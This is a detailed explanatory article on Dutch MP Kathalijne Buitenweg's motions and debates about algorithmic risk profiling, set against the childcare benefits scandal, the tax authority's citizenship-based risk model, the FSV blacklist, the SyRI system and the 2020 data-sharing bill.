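# Kathalijne Buitenweg on Discriminatory Risk Profiling in the Dutch Childcare Benefits Scandal

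## The childcare benefits scandal and the tax authority's risk systems

Kathalijne Buitenweg (born 1970) is a Dutch politician who sat in the House of Representatives for GroenLinks, a left-wing green party, from March 2017 to 2021. She had previously spent ten years in the European Parliament. In the House she worked on privacy, justice and digital policy, and chaired its temporary committee on the digital future. She did not stand for re-election in 2021. That June she joined the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation.

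Buitenweg made her statements about government risk profiles, blacklists and nationality during the years of the childcare benefits scandal (toeslagenaffaire). The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back whole years of childcare benefit. A parliamentary inquiry called this "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later. The tax authority had a model that scored applications, a database of people under suspicion, and teams that investigated groups. These drew on different data, and the model and the teams handled second nationality in opposite ways.

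### How an advance became a debt

Childcare benefit reimburses part of what working or studying parents pay for registered childcare. Low-income households can get back up to 96% of their costs and high-income households 33.3%, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report that the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP) completed in July 2020.

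The tax authority's benefits office pays this money in advance, based on what the parent has declared and usually before anyone has checked it. It later calculates the final entitlement and reclaims any overpayment. Some repayment is therefore normal, for example when a parent earns more than expected.

The damage came from the way officials treated mistakes. If the contract with the childcare provider lacked a signature, or parents paid their own share late or incompletely, officials took back everything the parents had received and stopped all future payments. For example, a hypothetical family with childcare costs of €12,000 a year and a benefit of 96% would receive €11,520 from the state and owe the provider €480. If they paid only €380, they would be €100 short but would have to repay the full €11,520. Poorer parents often ended up with larger debts because they had received more to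 begin with.

Staff who reviewed a file could mark a parent as a fraudster, however small the error. If that parent had also received more than €10,000 in a year, or had to repay more than €3,000 in total, the tax authority added the label "intent or gross negligence" by default, without investigating the parent's intent. Parents with this label could not repay in instalments. The invented family would cross both thresholds. Amnesty International found that the €3,000 threshold was used only to process thousands of requests for payment schemes more quickly.

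Political pressure had pushed the benefits office in this direction. From 2011 it concentrated more and more on fraud, and the "Bulgarian fraud" reinforced that focus. In that case, a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The tax authority also had to show that its new detection methods recovered enough money to cover their cost, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible whether or not the accusation was right. Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer.

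### The risk classification model

The risk classification model selected applications for staff to examine. It did not decide entitlement or establish fraud. The benefits office used it for both childcare benefit and housing benefit from April 2013 to November 2019, and formally shut it down in July 2020 because it did not comply with European data protection law. The fullest official account of how it worked is a letter to parliament of 26 November 2021, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

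Staff built the model in 2013 from a list of possible indicators and a set of applications that colleagues had already checked by hand and found correct or incorrect. The software looked for statistical links between the indicators and the results of these checks, and the office dropped indicators that predicted nothing. The indicators for childcare benefit included the type of care, the distance between home and childcare address, income, existing benefit debts, whether the applicant had a partner, and the number of children. For each indicator, the software set a weight and cut-off values, such as a distance of 10 kilometres. A small personal contribution weighed heavily because staff had often found errors in such files. Some values lowered the risk score.

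Every month, before payment, the model gave each draft decision a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Staff checked the decisions with the highest scores, going as far down the ranking as staffing allowed. Officials described the cut-off to the AP both as the hundred highest scores and as everything above 0.8, topped up with the next highest.

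The reviewers who checked these files saw neither the score nor the reason for it. They compared the application with the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something looked wrong. Hiding the score can help, since a reviewer who does not know that a file scored 0.95 has less reason to presume an error. But the reviewers also could not tell when the model had picked a file for a bad reason, and parents could not contest the reason because nobody could tell them what it was. Amnesty International called the model a black box on these grounds.

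Selection by the risk model could affect parents' payments before anyone opened the file. Amnesty describes this as a suspension of benefits. The Ministerie van Financiën explains more exactly that new applicants waited between one month and several months for their first payment, while parents with a running claim kept receiving the old amount and waited only for the increase they had requested. Documents also went missing, and the office then cut benefits that were in order. In September 2020, members of the liberal party D66 had asked whether the model could have financial consequences before any manual check. Their question appears in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2020), a collection of written questions from MPs. According to the ministry's later description, it could. The timing mattered a good deal legally, because the AP held that the human check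 kept the model outside the European rule against decisions made solely by automated means.

One of the indicators was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". The ministry said it was included because the Bulgarian fraud was in the news while staff were building the model, and because in their experience applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the application and made more mistakes. A "no" raised the score, but was never enough on its own to make it high. The model did not take into account which foreign nationality a person held, or whether they had a second nationality. A parent with Dutch and Turkish nationality therefore scored "yes", like a parent with only Dutch nationality, and a parent with Swedish and British nationality scored "no".

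The deputy national ombudsman questioned this indicator in 2013. After the benefits office explained it, he or she concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could have a discriminatory effect. The indicator stayed in the model for childcare benefit until October 2018. By then, retraining had shown that it no longer helped tell correct applications from incorrect ones. For housing benefit, it still had slight predictive value when the office removed it in 2019.

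When the benefits office examined the thousand highest scores for childcare benefit, it found a disproportionate number of people who lived in cities, had no Dutch nationality, had a family income below €20,000, had no partner, or used many hours of care for several children. This is partly because the benefit pays most to people on low incomes. The Ministerie van Financiën conceded that bias in the model or its use might explain some of the rest, and that for years staff had evaluated the model's technique and yield without sufficiently examining who received the highest scores.

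The government later told Amnesty International that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. That defence is weak, because a model that raises the score of everyone without Dutch nationality sorts people by nationality, even if it treats all other nationalities alike.

### The FSV

The Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, roughly "fraud signalling facility") was a list of people, whereas the model ranked applications. Staff in many parts of the tax authority used the FSV to record signals of possible fraud, such as a tip-off, something odd in a tax return or a request for information from another public body. They could add someone without proof of fraud, and the tax authority did not tell people they were on the list.

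Thousands of employees could consult the list. An entry could lead to stricter checks on a person's tax return or benefit claim, or to the refusal of a payment arrangement, which is why the list became known as a "blacklist". The tax authority took the FSV offline in February 2020. The AP examined it in a separate investigation, and in September 2020 members of the governing party VVD were still asking when the results would appear, according to the Tweede Kamer document.

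### Nationality in group fraud investigations

The third instrument was the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a joint team that several branches of the tax authority set up in 2013 to find "facilitators", people who organised benefit fraud on behalf of others. In childcare, the facilitator was usually the owner of a childcare organisation. Parents came to the team's attention because they were customers of that organisation.

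An investigation began with a signal, such as a municipal health service reporting a childminder with too many children in the house, or the benefits office noticing many people logging in from one internet address. Staff then ran a query on all the applicants connected with the signal. The standard request covered income, address, children, bank accounts and about fifteen other items, including "nationality 1" and "nationality 2". From 2014 an analyst summarised the result in a short internal document called the quick scan, which included a table counting the nationalities in the group. The next step, such as asking the childcare organisation for its contracts, was decided at a fortnightly meeting.

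So the second nationality of Dutch citizens, which the scoring model left out, was used here. The tax authority said that organised abuse tends to involve people from one milieu, and that a shared nationality, like family ties or a shared neighbourhood, could point to such a group. The AP found nothing in the queries or quick scans to support this. It also read the minutes of the fortnightly meetings from March 2018 to April 2019 and found no sign that nationality had decided the next step. It had no minutes for the earlier years.

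In two cases the benefits office went further and started from nationality itself. The first, "Arena", began with a tip about false deductions for charitable gifts in the income tax returns of 120 to 150 people. The returns came from one internet address, which belonged to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. In January 2014 the office responded by retrieving the data of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013, including 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit. The AP could not establish why a tip about at most 150 people had led to a search of that size. After a quick scan, the office itself found no clear link between nationality and abuse and thought location was the more likely explanation.

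The second case, "Beilen", followed in February 2014. The fiscal investigation service had noticed that two citizen service numbers from an earlier fraud case were active again. The benefits office then identified all 363 Bulgarian nationals who had applied for childcare benefit in the previous seven months, classed 246 of them as risky and decided to summon those 246 to the counter by letter.

The regulator, the AP, might have learned of these practices much sooner. In April 2017 it received a report that the benefits office kept lists of parents that included their second nationality. Members of the Christian Democratic party (CDA) identified the source as the owner of the childminding agency in "CAF 11", one of the team's cases. In July 2017 the tax authority told the AP that it held no such data, and the director of the benefits office did not correct this until April 2019. The CDA members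 accused the office of deliberate deception to protect its court cases against the parents. The AP recorded that the statement was wrong but did not rule on the motive.

### What the AP found in July 2020

The AP tested each use of nationality against two requirements of data protection law. A public body may process only the data it needs for its task, and it must process them fairly, which rules out discrimination.

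| Use of nationality | Period | Scale | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is entitled to benefit | Continuing | All applicants | Lawful |
| Keeping the second nationality of Dutch citizens | January 2014 into 2020 | 1.4 million people with two nationalities on file in May 2018 | Unlawful |
| Citizenship indicator in the risk classification model | At least March 2016 to October 2018 | All childcare benefit applications scored | Unlawful and discriminatory |
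| Monthly counts of applications per nationality | Ordered in July 2013, end unknown | All applicants | Unlawful and discriminatory |
| Queries and quick scans after a fraud signal | 2013 to 2019 | 213 queries from May 2018 to February 2019 | Unlawful and discriminatory |
| Searches for all Ghanaian or all Bulgarian applicants | January and February 2014 | 6,047 and 363 people | Unlawful and discriminatory |

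Nationality belongs in the first row because foreign nationals qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, and the rules for lawful residence differ by nationality. A second nationality doesn't affect a Dutch citizen's eligibility. The population register stopped supplying second nationalities in January 2014, but the benefits office kept the old records. In January 2020 it still held them for 110,000 Dutch citizens, of whom 3,400 had applied for childcare benefit.

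The AP reasoned that the model's yes/no question was too crude. A German who had registered with a Dutch municipality, or a Ghanaian with a valid residence permit, had the same right to benefit as a Dutch citizen but received a higher score. An indicator that combined nationality with registration and residence status would have been closer to the legal test and less intrusive. The benefits office bore the burden of proof and had produced no justification that satisfied the AP, though it could have argued that it wanted to predict mistakes on the form, not entitlement. The AP applied a stricter standard to the Ghanaian and Bulgarian searches, under which only "very weighty reasons" can justify singling out one nationality, and called the conduct extremely improper. It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million, as Computable reported.

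The AP stopped short of finding ethnic profiling. It argued that nationality is a legal status that does not by itself reveal ethnic origin, and it had found no evidence that the office aimed to distinguish by origin or could have foreseen doing so. Amnesty International concluded from the same facts that this was racial profiling, because nationality is one of the markers of an ethnic group and the office had used it as a sign of who was likely to cheat. The disagreement is largely about the legal test. Amnesty has the stronger argument on second nationality. A Dutch citizen's second nationality has no bearing on the right to benefit, and an investigator can learn little from it except where the person or their family comes from.

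### Why a score can seem to prove itself

Staff kept retraining the model on new examples, many of which were applications the model itself had selected. An invented example shows the danger. Of 1,000 applications, 200 come from non-Dutch nationals and 800 from Dutch citizens. Both groups make mistakes in 10% of applications, and the office can check 100 files. Using the model's scores, it checks 60 files from non-Dutch applicants and 40 from Dutch applicants, and finds six errors in the first group and four in the second. Non-Dutch applicants submitted 20% of the applications but account for 60% of the errors found, so anyone who looks only at the 60% will think the scores were right.

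The error rate per check is the same in both groups, at 10%. A model trained on correct files as well as incorrect ones can detect this, and the benefits office supplied both, along with some randomly chosen applications. That may partly explain why the citizenship indicator lost its predictive value. However, this safeguard fails if the checks themselves are skewed. When the office lost a parent's documents and marked the application as incorrect, it risked adding a false example to the training data.

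Now suppose the office stops using nationality and selects by postcode instead. One postcode group contains 240 applicants, 160 of them non-Dutch, and the office draws its 100 checks from that group at random. About 67 of the checks (100 × 160/240) are of non-Dutch nationals, more than the 60 under the old score. The postcode has become a proxy, a neutral-looking trait that stands in for a protected one. Across all 1,000 applications, a non-Dutch applicant now has a 33% chance of being checked, and a Dutch applicant has a chance of about 4%.

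## 2018 to mid-2020: Buitenweg's first motions on algorithms and discrimination

Buitenweg was pressing for checks on government algorithms by the spring of 2018, when the risk classification model still scored childcare benefit applications partly on Dutch citizenship. Her main example, however, was SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a system run by the social affairs ministry that linked databases to pick out people who might be committing fraud.

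Buitenweg worked mostly through motions, which are formal requests that the House votes on but that do not legally bind the government. A minister can accept a motion without a vote, leave the decision to the House or advise against it. The minister can also ask the MP to defer the motion, which postpones the vote, sometimes indefinitely.

### SyRI and the secret risk models

On 30 May 2018 the House's justice committee met Sander Dekker, the minister for legal protection, to discuss a report on big data by the WRR, a scientific council that advises the government. The report was two years old, and Buitenweg complained that politics was lagging behind the technology. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2018), the record of the meeting, contains her fullest early argument about risk profiling.

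Buitenweg said SyRI's purpose was widening. The municipality of Capelle aan den IJssel now used it to encourage "spontaneous" compliance with regulations and to fight urban decay. The Council of State had already warned that the system seriously limited people's private lives, because it targeted them as potential fraudsters. The government kept the risk models secret, so Buitenweg asked who tested them for bias.

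She pointed to New York, where the mayor had set up a task force to examine the algorithms used by the city's public services. By her account, it looked for discrimination by age, race, religion and citizenship, among other traits. A Dutch task force checking for the same traits would have had reason to question the tax authority's citizenship indicator. Buitenweg accepted that some algorithms had to remain secret for security reasons, but wanted someone to test those too.

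She also asked how much a human being has to contribute before a decision no longer counts as automated. She gave the example of an air passenger whom a computer picks for a check on every trip, which is unpleasant even when nothing comes of it. Michiel van Nispen of the Socialist Party (SP) similarly worried that an organisation could satisfy the rule by having someone press "OK". The childcare benefit system had this weakness. Its manual check kept the risk classification model outside the European ban on solely automated decisions, although selection by the model could itself delay a parent's money.

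Chris van Dam of the CDA admitted that he still had to study how SyRI worked, but agreed that people should be able to find out why a system lists them. Buitenweg replied that many people were on such a list because a combination of databases made them look like a "possible fraudster", and that being on it had consequences. She was talking about SyRI, but the same was true of the FSV, the tax authority's own database of fraud signals.

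### Three motions in June 2018

The debate continued in the full House on 6 June 2018. According to the Tweede Kamer's transcript, *Big data en de bescherming van persoonsgegevens*, Buitenweg said that citizens must be able to trace how the government reaches a decision, and that "the computer says no" cannot be an answer. She warned that the assumptions people build into algorithms, and into the choice of which data to collect, could lead to discrimination.

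She signed three motions. In the broadest, number 117, first signatory Kees Verhoeven of D66, Buitenweg and Van Nispen (2018) asked the government to aim to publish the workings and source code of algorithms with a considerable impact on citizens, and to say which data they used. If there were weighty reasons not to publish, the government should commission a technical audit for unintended discrimination and publish the result. In number 118, Verhoeven and Buitenweg (2018) asked for both disclosure and an audit, but only for SyRI.

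In motion 119, which she submitted alone, Buitenweg asked the government to explore wider options for collective court cases, because a large data project can affect society as a whole while the right to complain depends on harm to an individual. The motion was a practical addition to the other two, since someone flagged by a secret model may not know there is anything to complain about. A coalition of civil society organisations was already suing the state over SyRI, and a court stopped the system in February 2020.

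Jan Middendorp of the VVD described foreign algorithms that discriminate by skin colour as abject and said the Netherlands would of course never do this. Buitenweg asked whether it was certain that skin colour played no part in Dutch algorithms or in how officials pre-sorted the data. Middendorp said he hoped so. She then asked whether the VVD would support testing all algorithms, particularly in the security field, if necessary by a committee working in private. He answered that this repeated the motion and that his party opposed discrimination.

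Dekker used the tax authority to illustrate why full publication would not work. He said the formulas and decision trees it uses to find anomalies in masses of tax returns have to stay secret, because people acting in bad faith would adapt their returns to them. He also expected an enormous workload if the government had to publish every algorithm, from simple decision trees to complex systems.

The first objection has some force for figures that people declare themselves, but much less for a trait such as citizenship, which an applicant cannot change to fool the model. Motion 117 also addressed it, since an audit can report on discrimination without revealing the formula. Dekker partly conceded this, offering to look for a "quality test" for algorithms that had to stay secret. He also promised a letter on the whole subject in the third quarter of the year. In return, he asked Verhoeven to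 postpone the motion, and the three sponsors agreed.

He wanted motion 118 held over as well, because SyRI was the responsibility of Tamara van Ark, the state secretary for social affairs. Verhoeven hesitated, saying the matter had dragged on long enough, but he held it over when it was time to vote, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Big data en de bescherming van persoonsgegevens* (2018). Dekker accepted Buitenweg's own motion without a vote, and the right-wing PVV had its opposition noted. So the House did not vote that June on either request for an audit.

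Motion 117 would have covered the risk classification model, because a model that can hold up a family's benefit has a considerable impact. An auditor who compared scores by citizenship would have seen the difference. That might not have changed anything, since the deputy ombudsman had asked about the citizenship indicator in 2013 and it stayed in the model for another five years. The duty to publish the result might have mattered more than the audit, because MPs and journalists could then have asked why a German or Ghanaian parent started with a higher score. It is less clear whether the motion would have covered the group fraud investigations. Staff there ran database queries and counted nationalities in a table, which few people would call an algorithm, though the motion also mentioned "analysis methods".

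### June 2019: the extra hurdle

At a committee meeting on 13 June 2019, Buitenweg complimented Dekker on his letter to the House about privacy between citizens and between citizens and businesses. She added that she had heard far less about this when the House was deciding on government systems such as SyRI. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2019), she quoted an organiser of the protest against SyRI in the Rotterdam neighbourhoods of Hillesluis and Bloemhof, who said the system distrusted residents in advance without making clear why. Buitenweg asked whether the government should have to explain why it marks an address as high-risk.

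She then applied the same reasoning to banks, asking whether a bank could run extra checks on people from a certain postcode without explaining why it had chosen that area. Dekker opposed refusing customers or charging them more because of their profile, but she asked whether a company could still make access harder by demanding more proof of their finances for that reason.

That last question led to her motion of 25 June. In *Motie van het lid Buitenweg*, Buitenweg (2019) noted that the cabinet found it unacceptable for companies to refuse goods or services to groups on the basis of an algorithm, with no person involved. The cabinet thought, however, that a company could ask some groups for additional information first. Buitenweg argued that this extra hurdle could be a form of indirect discrimination and asked the government to investigate how to prevent that.

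Discrimination is direct when a company treats someone worse because of a protected trait such as ethnic origin. It is indirect when a rule looks neutral but puts one protected group at a particular disadvantage and the company cannot justify it. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a phone contract, 300 with a migration background and 700 without. The company's algorithm asks everyone in certain postcodes for three payslips. Those postcodes are home to 200 of the 300 applicants with a migration background and 70 of the 700 without. The demand therefore affects 67% of applicants with a migration background and 10% of the others, even though the rule doesn't mention origin and the company has refused nobody. If one in five of those asked gives up, 40 of the 300 applicants with a migration background (13%) drop out, compared with 14 of the other 700 (2%).

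The company may still have a defence. It would have to show that it has a legitimate aim, such as avoiding unpaid bills, that using the postcode helps achieve that aim, and that a less harmful check, such as looking at each applicant's own payment history, would not be enough. That is why the motion said the hurdle "can" be discriminatory.

The risk classification model created a similar hurdle for parents, but Buitenweg's motion did not cover that case because the motion dealt only with the supply of goods and services, and its example involved companies.

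Dekker left the decision to the House, provided he could read the motion as a request to examine what exactly indirect discrimination means. He said he would try to include this in guidelines on algorithms planned for the autumn, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2019). He promised less than the motion asked for, which was to prevent indirect discrimination. The House adopted the motion on 2 July, with only Forum voor Democratie (FvD), a right-wing populist party, voting against, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2019).

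The motion probably won such wide support partly because it demanded so little. Two weeks earlier, the House had voted on a motion about supervising the government's own algorithms. Verhoeven and Van der Molen (2019) wrote in *Motie van de leden Verhoeven en Van der Molen* that these algorithms were in use everywhere in government without anyone having a clear view of them. That motion passed with GroenLinks's support, but two governing parties, the VVD and the ChristenUnie, voted against it, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Digitale Overheid* (2019).

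### The committee on the digital future

In May 2020 the temporary committee on the digital future, which Buitenweg chaired, advised the House to set up a permanent committee for digital affairs. The 2018 debates had already shown why such a committee might help. Dekker could speak about privacy law but referred questions about SyRI to Van Ark, and the tax authority came under the finance ministry. Van Dam doubted whether the justice committee was the right place for the discussion and had long argued for a separate committee.

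The House followed the advice after the March 2021 election. By then Buitenweg was leaving parliament and the cabinet had fallen over the childcare benefits scandal, so the new committee could only deal with the aftermath.

### June 2020: government safeguards for companies

On 4 June 2020, Buitenweg returned to the subject of algorithms in the private sector. By then the government had written guidelines for its own use of algorithms and was working on an impact assessment (a structured review of an algorithm's risks) and legal safeguards. In *Motie van het lid Buitenweg*, Buitenweg (2020) pointed out that companies also used AI to make decisions and target potential customers, which could lead to unequal treatment or manipulation. She asked the government to have the risks of far-reaching private algorithms mapped. She also asked it to examine how far its guidelines and impact assessments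 could apply to companies, and how policy could encourage this until European legislation arrived.

The motion presented the government's safeguards as an example for business. A month later the AP completed its report on the benefits office, which found unlawful and discriminatory processing. Most of the conduct in the report predated the new guidelines, so it doesn't refute the motion, but it does show that the existence of guidelines is weak evidence of what officials have been doing.

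MPs kept making similar requests for years. The government wrote a guide to "non-discrimination by design" for public and private bodies. Van Baarle, Kathmann and Leijten (2022), in *Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s*, asked it to spread the guide among companies. In May 2024 Kathmann called for an overview of the algorithms used by private organisations on which people depend heavily, such as schools, care providers and financial firms. This was similar to the survey Buitenweg had wanted. Ergin (2025), in *Motie van het lid Ergin*, asked to what extent private parties applied the guide.

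### Who spoke for GroenLinks on the tax authority

Buitenweg is not known to have given a speech or asked a parliamentary question in these years about the tax authority's treatment of parents, the FSV or second nationality. None of her motions named the tax authority either. This is partly because she covered justice and privacy for GroenLinks, while her colleague Bart Snels covered tax and was still speaking for the party on the subject in February 2021. Her arguments about secret risk models would also have applied to the benefits office, but she made them about SyRI, banks and airports.

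The party's leader, Jesse Klaver, did name the tax authority in a motion on 1 July 2020, during a debate on institutional racism. In *Motie van het lid Klaver c.s*, Klaver, Jetten and colleagues (2020) stated that ethnic profiling occurred in many places in government and business. They listed the tax authority, municipalities and the probation service as users of algorithms to detect fraud and crime. They also warned that mortgage lenders and insurers might be profiling people indirectly through postcodes, the same concern Buitenweg had raised about banks a year earlier.

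The motion declared all direct and indirect ethnic profiling undesirable. It asked the government to investigate how risk profiles contributed to such profiling and to propose remedies before the next cabinet formation. Rob Jetten (D66), Lodewijk Asscher (PvdA), Farid Azarkan (DENK) and Esther Ouwehand (PvdD) signed it with Klaver. Buitenweg did not, which probably means little, because all five signatories led their parties in the House. The motion is evidence of the position of GroenLinks and its leader in July 2020, and it went further than anything Buitenweg had put to a vote under her own name. On 9 July, at Klaver's request, the interior minister sent the House a letter about research into algorithms and the role of risk profiles in ethnic profiling.

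## December 2020 to February 2021: the data-sharing bill, the inquiry report and the fall of the cabinet

Buitenweg made her most detailed case against risk profiling on 7 December 2020, in a committee debate on the data-sharing bill (Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden, WGS). The bill, which critics called "super SyRI", gave four existing partnerships a legal basis for pooling and analysing personal data. The Financial Expertise Centre brings public bodies together with private parties such as banks. iCOV looks for criminal and unexplained wealth, the regional RIEC centres fight organised crime, and the care and safety houses discuss people with complex problems. The police, prosecutors, municipalities and the tax authority each took part in at least one of these partnerships.

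The partnerships already shared data under agreements they had written themselves. The government's first draft of the bill would have covered partnerships in general. The Council of State had found that far too broad. The new version named the four partnerships, but the government could still add others by decree. Michiel van Nispen of the SP counted 68 references to such decrees in the bill.

### Buitenweg's argument

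According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2020), Buitenweg supported the bill's aim of making it easier for organisations to share data to fight money laundering, fraud and organised crime. But she worried about where this would end. She quoted the WRR, the scientific council whose big data report the House had discussed in 2018. The council had written that politicians can justify each new link between two systems at the time, but never seriously debate the end result. Buitenweg thought the decrees would work this way and called them "back doors".

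She objected mainly that a decree would be enough to permit automated analysis, in which algorithms search the pooled data for patterns or compare people with a profile. The state would then be labelling people as potential offenders when they might have done nothing wrong. She said officials were already checking how much water people used. High use might mean that more people lived at an address than had registered there, and low use might mean that nobody lived there. In her view, people at the bottom of society faced most of these checks.

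The bill required partnerships to explain their patterns and indicators to the public. Buitenweg said this was not enough, because a minister can tell a clear story about a model that nobody can verify. She wanted someone to look "under the bonnet". Her example was an algorithm that could tell wolves from arctic foxes, apparently by recognising the animals but actually by detecting the snow in the background of the fox pictures.

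She also argued that the bill's own duty of care ruled out self-learning algorithms that nobody could check. A partnership could give results to third parties only after a person had confirmed that they had been produced carefully, and nobody can confirm that without being able to follow how the algorithm reached them. Specialists could read the weights in the benefits office's risk classification model, but the staff reviewing the files could not, which shows that checking an algorithm depends on who has access to it as well as on the technique it uses.

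Finally, Buitenweg cited the American author Virginia Eubanks on how government algorithms often deepen inequality. Governments have more contact with people who need their help, and so hold more data about them. Buitenweg asked how the partnerships would prevent feedback loops and who would supervise this. If the AP were to do this, it would need more money, since its chairman had called its backlog laughable.

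Buitenweg did not mention the childcare benefits scandal in the debate. Her words about people labelled as potential fraudsters closely fit the parents in that scandal, but she was talking about SyRI. Van Nispen, who spoke after her, said the scandal had shown what data processing can lead to without proper supervision, and recalled that the authorities had accused parents of intent or gross negligence. Kees Verhoeven (D66) brought up the FSV and asked the government to wait for the lessons of the parliamentary inquiry. Attje Kuiken (PvdA) noted that the tax authority had gone looking for facilitators but had mostly harmed individuals.

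### How the bill differed from SyRI

The House had passed the SyRI legislation without a debate, which Buitenweg called shameful. A court in The Hague had since stopped the system. Van Nispen said it did so because the government could use secret risk models to analyse large amounts of data about people it did not suspect of anything, without telling them or giving them any way to defend themselves.

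Ferdinand Grapperhaus, the CDA justice minister, said the court had been unable to see what the government was doing with SyRI, whereas the new bill set out purposes, safeguards and a duty to explain. Buitenweg asked twice whether the bill would make SyRI's large-scale linking of databases impossible. Grapperhaus never said it would. He showed that partnerships would work under tighter rules than SyRI had, but left open whether they could run the same kind of analysis.

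He had also written that SyRI, unlike the bill, left people uninformed. Buitenweg asked how they would now find out, and said she would not read an annual report about something she didn't know existed. At the end of the debate, Grapperhaus answered that article 14 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already required organisations to inform people actively.

That was weaker than it sounded, because the clause he cited deals with automated decision-making, and the bill's human check could put an analysis outside that clause, as had happened with the risk classification model. Article 14 also exempts data that a law expressly requires an organisation to obtain or disclose, if that law protects people's interests.

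Grapperhaus stated for the record that the partnerships would not process data on nationality, race or ethnic origin. This did not resolve Buitenweg's concern about skewed data, because a postcode can be a proxy for origin. When she pressed him on who would inspect the models, he first postponed his answer. He then listed an impact assessment, the government's 2019 guidelines on algorithms, the AP and the partnerships' "legality advisory committees", which would consist mainly of the members' own privacy officers. The AP would therefore have to do most of the independent checking, and its staff was to stay at 184 full-time posts in 2021.

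### Purpose limitation

The longest dispute was over purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may use personal data only for the purpose it collected them for or for a compatible one. Buitenweg gave the example of schools, which keep data on pupils to teach them. If a decree brought schools into a partnership, they would have to supply data for a completely different purpose.

Grapperhaus repeatedly referred to article 1.7, under which a partnership could give results to a member only for a public task compatible with the partnership's purpose. Buitenweg pointed out that this article covered the partnership's results, whereas she was objecting to article 1.5, which covered the data supplied to it.

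He eventually confirmed that members could supply data even if the new purpose was incompatible with the original one. He said the GDPR allows this if a law explicitly provides for it, and that the bill would be that law. A member could still refuse for weighty reasons.

Purpose limitation has exceptions, as Grapperhaus rightly said, but a law that uses them must still be necessary and proportionate, and much depends on how narrowly it defines the new purpose. The care and safety houses, for instance, were to prevent and combat crime, serious nuisance and unsafe situations. Verhoeven objected that almost any narrow purpose fits inside such a broad one, so the exception would become the rule.

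### The votes and the later course of the law

The House voted on 17 December. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* records the results for the bill and its amendments, and its *Stemming andere motie Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020) records the vote on the motion against discrimination.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Minister's advice | Result |
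|---|---|---|---|
| End the law after five years | Buitenweg | Against | Rejected |
| Allow only algorithms with traceable and checkable results | Buitenweg | Left to the House | Adopted unanimously |
| Remove the "weighty reasons" for withholding an explanation of an analysis | Van Nispen and Buitenweg | Against | Adopted |
| Remove the power to add partnerships by decree | Van Nispen | Against | Rejected |
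| Let partnerships share results with each other | Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (VVD) | Left to the House | Adopted |
| Motion: clarify how partnerships must prevent discrimination and who supervises this | Van Nispen and Buitenweg | Left to the House, if in line with Buitenweg's amendment on algorithms | Adopted |

Buitenweg proposed the five-year limit to address the problem of small steps. In *Amendement van het lid Buitenweg*, Buitenweg (2020) argued that nobody could yet foresee the risks of such far-reaching powers. Under her amendment, the powers would lapse after five years, the partnerships would fall back on existing privacy law, and a minister who wanted to continue would have to submit a new bill. Grapperhaus replied that crime was not a temporary problem and that, if the powers lapsed, the partnerships would carry on without the new safeguards. He preferred an evaluation after five years,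 which could lead to changes but would not require the law's supporters to win a new vote, as Buitenweg's proposal did.

Buitenweg won unanimous support on traceability. She and Van Nispen also defeated the minister on explanations, with help from the PVV. GroenLinks still voted against the amended bill, as did the SP, DENK, the PvdD and D66, a governing party. The PvdA voted in favour.

The bill then spent more than three years in the Senate. Van Nispen, Buitenweg and Verhoeven had proposed asking the Council of State and the AP for new advice before the House voted, but Grapperhaus had advised against it. The Senate later obtained that advice from both, according to the Eerste Kamer's 2024 debate *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*. In November 2021 the AP accepted that fighting serious crime could justify deep intrusions into privacy. The Council of State advised that,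 before starting automated processing, a partnership should make sure it could take the necessary care, which depended more on expert staff than on further rules.

Arie Griffioen of the BBB, a farmers' party, told the Senate that iCOV's members wanted to admit the military police without waiting for the law. This supports both Buitenweg's warning about gradual expansion and Grapperhaus's point that the partnerships would keep working, and growing, without a law. The Senate approved the bill in June 2024, and it took effect in 2025.

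### "Ongekend onrecht"

On the day the House passed the data-sharing bill, the parliamentary inquiry committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The committee's chairman, Chris van Dam of the CDA, had spoken in favour of the bill ten days earlier.

The committee concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority for treating parents as fraudsters over minor errors and for giving too little weight to their individual circumstances. It criticised ministers for the political pressure to tackle fraud and for the poor information the House received. Parliament shared the blame because it had passed strict legislation that made little allowance for hardship. For years, the administrative courts had upheld the practice of reclaiming the full benefit, although the law did not compel them to. The highest of these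 courts is part of the Council of State, whose advisory side Buitenweg joined the following June.

The House accepted its part in this. Segers (2021), in *Motie van het lid Segers c.s*, named two harsh anti-fraud laws that MPs had passed and noted that MPs had ignored the Council of State's advice on matters such as a hardship clause. The House unanimously adopted *Motie van het lid Dijkhoff c.s* (Dijkhoff, Omtzigt and colleagues, 2021), which endorsed the committee's findings.

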